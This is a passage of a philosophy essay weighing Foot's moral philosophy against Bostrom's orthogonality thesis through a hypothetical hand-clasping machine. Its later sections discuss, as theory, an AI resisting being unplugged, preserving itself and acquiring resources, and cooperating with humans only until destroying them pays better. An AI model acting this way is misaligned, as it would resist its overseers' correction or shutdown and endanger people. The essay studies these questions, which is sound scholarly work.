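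She now allowed, however, that this leaves some questions open. Mac Cumhaill, in *Depicting Human Form*, describes Foot's position as having fixed starting points and some "play" in the system. It is fixed, for instance, that killing human beings is objectionable. But Foot wrote in a footnote that there is "a genuine choice" whether to count the unborn as human beings, with the rights that brings, before they can live independently. When people run out of reasons on a question like this, they may insist that something "just is" wrong, as though an authority stood behind them. Foot thought this was a fiction. She contrasted it with the way we talk about taste. Nobody supposes that Tibetans are mistaken in liking rancid yak's butter in their tea, but in morals we are much less willing to say that other people's judgements may be true for them.

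This was a concession to Hare, who had always said that moral reasoning reaches a point where people have to decide. It also leaves room for disputes like the one between the rationalist and the housewife. But people decide only after the connection with benefit and harm has ruled out many things, including the hand-clapping prohibition. Foot was not comfortable with the paper. According to Mac Cumhaill, she left it out of her 1978 collection and included it in the 2002 one only "hesitantly", because she had later become able to speak more robustly about the objectivity of moral judgement. Even in *Natural Goodness* (2001), her last major work, she wrote that she had very little idea how much "play" there would turn out to be.

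### Can an expressivist accept the limit?

By the 1990s Foot and Hare were arguing partly about what to call him. Hare (1995), in *Off on the Wrong Foot*, replied to a lecture in which she had attacked "subjectivists" and "noncognitivists", including him, though she allowed him in a footnote to reject the names. He answered that this was not just a matter of terminology, and that her use of the words made him suspect she had not fully understood the issues or what he had said about them.

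Hare had explained his position in "Objective Prescriptions", in the collection *Ethics*, edited by Phillips Griffiths. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie had argued that people use moral words to pick out properties of actions, and that no such properties exist. Hare thought that people who believed they were using moral words this way had misunderstood what they themselves meant. This is a good reason not to treat Hare as saying that moral judgements report feelings. But it does not answer Foot's hedgehog example, because Foot objected to identifying moral principles by how people hold them, and that objection applies whatever his theory is called.

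The expressivists Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn later developed the non-cognitivist tradition by saying more about which attitudes moral judgements express. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard proposed that to think an action wrong is, roughly, to accept norms on which it makes sense for the agent to feel guilty and for other people to be angry with him. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn described a staircase that leads from disliking something to hostility towards people who do it, and then to wanting others to share that hostility. On the face of it, the hedgehog people could satisfy either description. They might feel guilty about glancing at a hedgehog by moonlight, be angry with neighbours who looked, and expect everyone else to be angry too.

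An expressivist who doesn't want to call this a morality could say that guilt and anger usually respond to injury or betrayal, and that people are unlikely to feel them about hedgehogs. But this makes the rule only improbable, as Hare thought it was. To get a conceptual limit, the expressivist would have to build a belief into the attitude, as Foot did with rudeness. Perhaps nothing counts as moral guilt unless the person thinks he has done some damage or let someone down. The belief can't simply be that he has done wrong, because the theory would then explain moral judgement in terms of moral judgement.

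I see no reason why an expressivist could not do this. He would have to give up the assumption that a person can count any fact he likes as evidence for a moral judgement, but he could still hold that a person may accept the evidence and refuse the verdict. The fact that moral disapproval requires a belief about harm does not imply that everyone with that belief must disapprove. Foot denied that people can refuse in this way once they have agreed to discuss a moral question, so she would still disagree with him.

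The change would create a problem for expressivists, who have long used cases like the missionary and the cannibals to show that people with very different standards can disagree morally. If moral attitudes require certain beliefs, we have no moral disagreement with the hedgehog people, since their attitude is of another kind. Foot accepted this consequence. An expressivist can accept it too and still say there is a conflict, like the one between Stevenson's friends who disagreed about where to eat. If the hedgehog people want to drive out a man for looking and his friends want him to stay, the two groups can't both have what they want.

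## Could a highly intelligent agent still make hand-clasping its final goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagined artificial intelligences whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, to calculate the digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He thought it would be easier to build a machine with a goal like these than one with human values. A machine whose final goal is to clasp a pair of hands three times an hour would be a similar case.

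Foot holds that nobody can call hand-clasping good without a special background. Her two papers are about what people can judge. Concluding from them that no highly intelligent agent could make hand-clasping its final goal requires a further step, from what an agent can judge to what it can pursue.

### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, but neither exception applies to hand-clasping.

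Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Derek Parfit, for example, described a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, since a man with this preference could still be extremely good at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

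Bostrom considered the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would change what it wanted. The objection fails if David Hume was right that no belief can move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom did not rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He also argued that even if there are objective moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking the abilities needed to understand them.

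The thesis is hard to refute partly because it is a modest claim. It concerns which agents are possible, and Bostrom did not infer from it that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked. A critic who wants to use Foot against it has to show that an agent with great skill in planning could not have a pointless goal.

### Wanting what one does not judge good

An agent could accept everything Foot said about hand-clasping and still make it its final goal. A person who smokes while believing that he ought to stop also pursues something he judges bad. But the smoker at least enjoys his cigarettes, while the agent need not get anything from clasping its hands. To show that such an agent is impossible, a critic would have to show that there are limits on what an agent can want, as well as on what it can judge good.

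Anscombe had argued for such a limit in *Intention* (1957), two years before "Moral Beliefs" appeared. She suggested that anyone who thinks a person can want just anything should tell someone "I want a saucer of mud" and, when asked what for, reply that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. She thought a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what was desirable about the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or perhaps he would like to have something of his own. She held that if he rejects every such suggestion, his word "want" no longer makes sense.

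Anscombe's claim is stronger than Foot's, but it allows a great deal. She required only that what a person wants seem good to them in some way, not necessarily a moral one. She could even make sense of Satan's "Evil, be thou my good" in *Paradise Lost*, because Satan can say that he values his refusal to submit. An agent that found clasping its hands soothing would therefore meet her requirement, and an agent would fail it only if it saw nothing good in clasping at all.

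Another of Anscombe's examples suggests that even this agent could have the goal. She imagined a man who hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof, and says he is doing it for no particular reason. She thought his words would be unintelligible unless he was joking. Yet an onlooker could predict much of what he does without having any idea why he wants green books on his roof. For example, he would pass over the red books, and if someone took away his ladder, he would presumably look for another.

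A defender of Anscombe could reply that we have no grounds for saying an agent has a goal, and not just a mechanism that repeats the same movement, unless we have some idea of what it sees in that goal. This is a fair point about a machine that only clasps and unclasps its hands, but it is much less convincing if the machine takes off its gloves when they get in the way, orders new fingers before the old ones wear out, and finds another source of power when someone unplugs it. The best explanation of such varied behaviour is that the machine is working towards more clasping.

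Anscombe's followers might still refuse to call this wanting. She described trying to get something as the primitive sign of wanting, and she thought that only creatures with sensation could try to get things. Bostrom could agree not to call it wanting, because his thesis needs only a system that plans effectively towards some end. He allowed for intelligent systems so alien that nothing in them corresponds to human beliefs or desires. Anscombe's argument therefore limits how well we could understand the hand-clasper without limiting what it could do.

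### Hands, eyes and Thrasymachus

One could also attack the thesis by arguing that every agent has reason to be just, whatever it wants, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise this. Foot argued in the second half of "Moral Beliefs" that every human being has such a reason.

Foot began with physical injury, which stops some part of the body from working properly. She thought everybody has reason to avoid it. A person may sometimes have a better reason to accept an injury, but he would avoid it if he could get the same benefit another way. Her opponents could say that a man might happen not to want anything for which he needs his hands or eyes. Foot answered that hands and eyes play a part in so many activities that only a man with no wants at all could do without them. She thought people need prudence, courage and temperance in a similar way, since anyone may have to face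 something frightening or resist a harmful pleasure.

Justice was harder, because it often benefits other people and disadvantages the just person. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus says that injustice is more profitable. Foot thought that if she could not answer him, nobody could go on recommending justice as a virtue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her answer, people pursue their aims among others who can help or hinder them, so they all benefit from keeping promises and respecting one another, and each has reason to become just.

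Foot's argument about injury closely resembles another of Bostrom's theses, instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. An intelligent hand-clasper would therefore take good care of its hands. But it would do so in order to clasp them, which gives it no reason to choose a different goal.

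The same is true of its reasons for dealing justly with people. Bostrom described an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with humans as long as this produces more digits. If it ever expects to calculate more by destroying them, its behaviour will suddenly change, in line with Thrasymachus's view that injustice is worth choosing when it is more profitable.

### The tight corner

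Foot knew that human beings face a milder version of this problem, which she called the "tight corner". A person may agree that being just usually benefits him and then find that acting justly would get him killed. In 1959 she replied that it is a mistake to look at the harm single just actions do to the person, because everybody has reason to acquire the general disposition to be just. Someone who stops acting justly whenever it would harm him doesn't have that disposition.

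Foot later decided that her earlier defence was not good enough, since justice can require people to act against their own interests. Gavin Lawrence pointed out that the defence had already taken this into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot never argued that it was the wrong kind of defence. Such a defence may well show that people have reason to raise their children to be just and to want to be just themselves, but it is less clear that it gives a man in the tight corner a reason to die.

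In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Foot gave up the claim that everyone has reason to be moral. A hypothetical imperative gives a person a reason only if he has a certain purpose. Whether someone ought to buy a plane ticket to New York, for instance, usually depends on whether he wants to go there. Moral rules don't seem to depend on a person's purposes in this way, since people don't withdraw "You ought not to lie" when they learn that the liar has something to gain. But rules of etiquette don't seem to either, and Foot thought it obvious that a man who doesn't care about good manners may have no reason to follow them. She concluded that someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is guilty "of villainy but not of inconsistency".

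In 1972, Foot accepted that a clear-headed agent might care nothing for morality. But she did not fully agree with Hume, because she still thought that everyone has reason to look after their own interests, whatever they want. So she would presumably have agreed with Parfit that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational.

### Foot's second change of mind

Foot changed her position again in *Natural Goodness* (2001), after her friend Warren Quinn asked why practical rationality would matter so much if it could be rational to do something despicable. Most philosophers had started with a theory of rationality and then tried to show that acting morally was rational under that theory. Quinn suggested testing the theory of rationality against morality instead.

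Foot (2004), in *Rationality and Goodness*, applied this to a farm boy from the Sudetenland who refused to join the SS. In February 1944 he wrote to his parents that he and a friend had been condemned to death, and that they would rather die than stain their consciences. If reasons depend on present desires, his choice is rational only if we ignore how much he must have wanted to live. A theory based on self-interest doesn't make it rational either, because he would have been safer in the SS. Foot thought that he had obviously chosen well, and that any theory that made his choice look irrational was at fault.

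On this view, an agent who lives for hand-clasping and ignores the needs of everyone around it falls short in practical rationality. This need not conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because Foot meant something quite different by "rationality" from what Bostrom meant by "intelligence". Voorhoeve asked her about the "cool calculating man" of her earlier work, who cares nothing for morality and never will. She conceded that "irrational" might not be exactly the word for him. She still called him defective because he fails to recognise and act on something that is a reason, but she did not suggest that his calculations would go wrong.

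Foot also challenged Voorhoeve to explain what is wrong with a young smoker who says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. If this is a failure of rationality, she argued, it is very hard to include prudence in rationality and leave out justice and charity. This is a serious objection to the common view that a rational person must look after himself but need not care about others. It doesn't apply to Bostrom, because he didn't include prudence in intelligence, as his use of Parfit's example shows.

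Foot wrote that wise people know the means to their ends and also what those ends are worth. Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers only knowledge of means. Foot did not think that being clever was enough to know what ends are worth. In her view, anyone who cares enough can acquire wisdom without exceptional intelligence, and knowing what ends are worth depends partly on a person's attachments. A brilliant planner with the wrong attachments could therefore lack wisdom, which is very close to Bostrom's view.

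### Agents of another kind

A critic might still insist on the richer notion of rationality and argue that a truly rational agent would have to give up hand-clasping. In Foot's later work, whether that is true depends on what kind of creature the agent is. An owl that can't see in the dark is defective, but a human being who can't is not, because human beings don't hunt at night. Foot told Voorhoeve that a peacock needs its tail's colour to find a mate, but that the patch of blue on a blue tit has, as far as she knew, no such use, so a blue tit without it would be merely unusual. She thought that human beings need courage, temperance and justice because of the way they live.

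Foot's reasoning might extend to some non-human creatures. Bostrom thought that evolved intelligent aliens would probably care about food, injury and their offspring, and that a social species might also resent free-riders and value loyalty. Such creatures would need something like justice, and one that spent its life clasping its forelimbs would probably fail by the standards of its kind.

An artificial agent need not care about any of these things. Foot took her account of natural standards from her student Michael Thompson, who applied it to living things. A fern's growth can go wrong in a way that a rubbish heap's can't. The account provides no standards for a machine that isn't alive. Such a machine may still be bad by its makers' standards, for example if they built it to exercise patients' hands and it spends all day clasping its own. But failing to meet those standards gives it no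 obvious reason to stop, and if they built it simply to clasp its hands, it does meet them.

Foot's 1959 argument applies somewhat better to machines, because it relied on mutual dependence rather than membership of a species. A machine that needs people to supply its electricity has some reason to keep its agreements with them. Foot also argued that an unjust man would need enormous vigilance to hide his injustice from everyone around him. Both reasons weaken as an agent becomes more capable. A machine that could run its own power stations and keep track of every lie it had told would be at little risk from being found out, and Bostrom was most concerned with machines like that.

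A follower of Kant might answer that moral reasons bind all rational beings, whatever their bodies or species. If that is true, it may be what the critic needs, but Foot's argument can't establish it. She based her account of good reasoning on facts about human life, and those facts don't settle what good reasoning would require of something that doesn't live as we do.

### Would it reconsider its goal?

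Other critics argue from what intelligence involves. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accepted Bostrom's thesis for what they called instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. They objected to combining the thesis with the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence and escape human control, because they thought a machine would need general intelligence to do that. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

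Müller and Cannon imagined a much improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such machines assume the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon asked why it could not also realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning. They saw no principled reason why it could have some of these thoughts but not others. They thought a person raised to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it, so a machine that surpassed humans in nearly every respect should be able to do the same.

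Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agreed that the machine could reflect on its goal but doubted that it would change it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. Because it still has its original goal, it will compare the two by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will usually keep the goal it has. It would change its goal, however, if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did so, and promised to maintain a mountain of them if it complied.

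Häggström also argued that the Go program might reject the thought about promises because the thought is false for that program. If the program's only goal is to win, he said, then "better" means better for winning. Foot's argument about "rude" gives a good reason to doubt this. A machine's goal of winning at Go doesn't change what "better" means in a remark about promises. The machine could still understand that killing people harms them and that breaking promises is wrong.

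But Häggström had another reply, which does not depend on the meaning of "better". He imagined the machine working out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, and answering "Yes, but so what", because it cares about winning at Go instead. Foot can correct the machine's use of moral words, but her account of those words does not make it care whether its actions are wrong.

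Häggström said that a highly intelligent agent would be guaranteed to care about morality only if objective moral truths existed, every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled such an agent to act on them. He was sceptical but did not rule this out. He also admitted that his defence was somewhat circular, because he assumed that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips. Foot thought moral judgement was objective, but she did not claim that knowing what is moral compels people to act on it. If it did, her cool calculating man would be impossible.

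Some critics focus more on which machines people are likely to build than on which are possible. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a machine whose general intelligence grew rapidly would come to see that pleasure is worth pursuing and suffering is bad. On this view, skill in reaching goals is only one part of rationality, and we have no special reason to expect a machine to gain that part alone. The post opens with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reason for rejecting what he called the "practical version" of the thesis. Anyone who accepts it, Aaronson said, can't regard education and knowledge as instruments of moral improvement.

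Education may well improve people who already care about one another, as most do to some extent. Whether learning would have a similar effect on a machine depends on the goals it starts with, and perhaps on how people train it.
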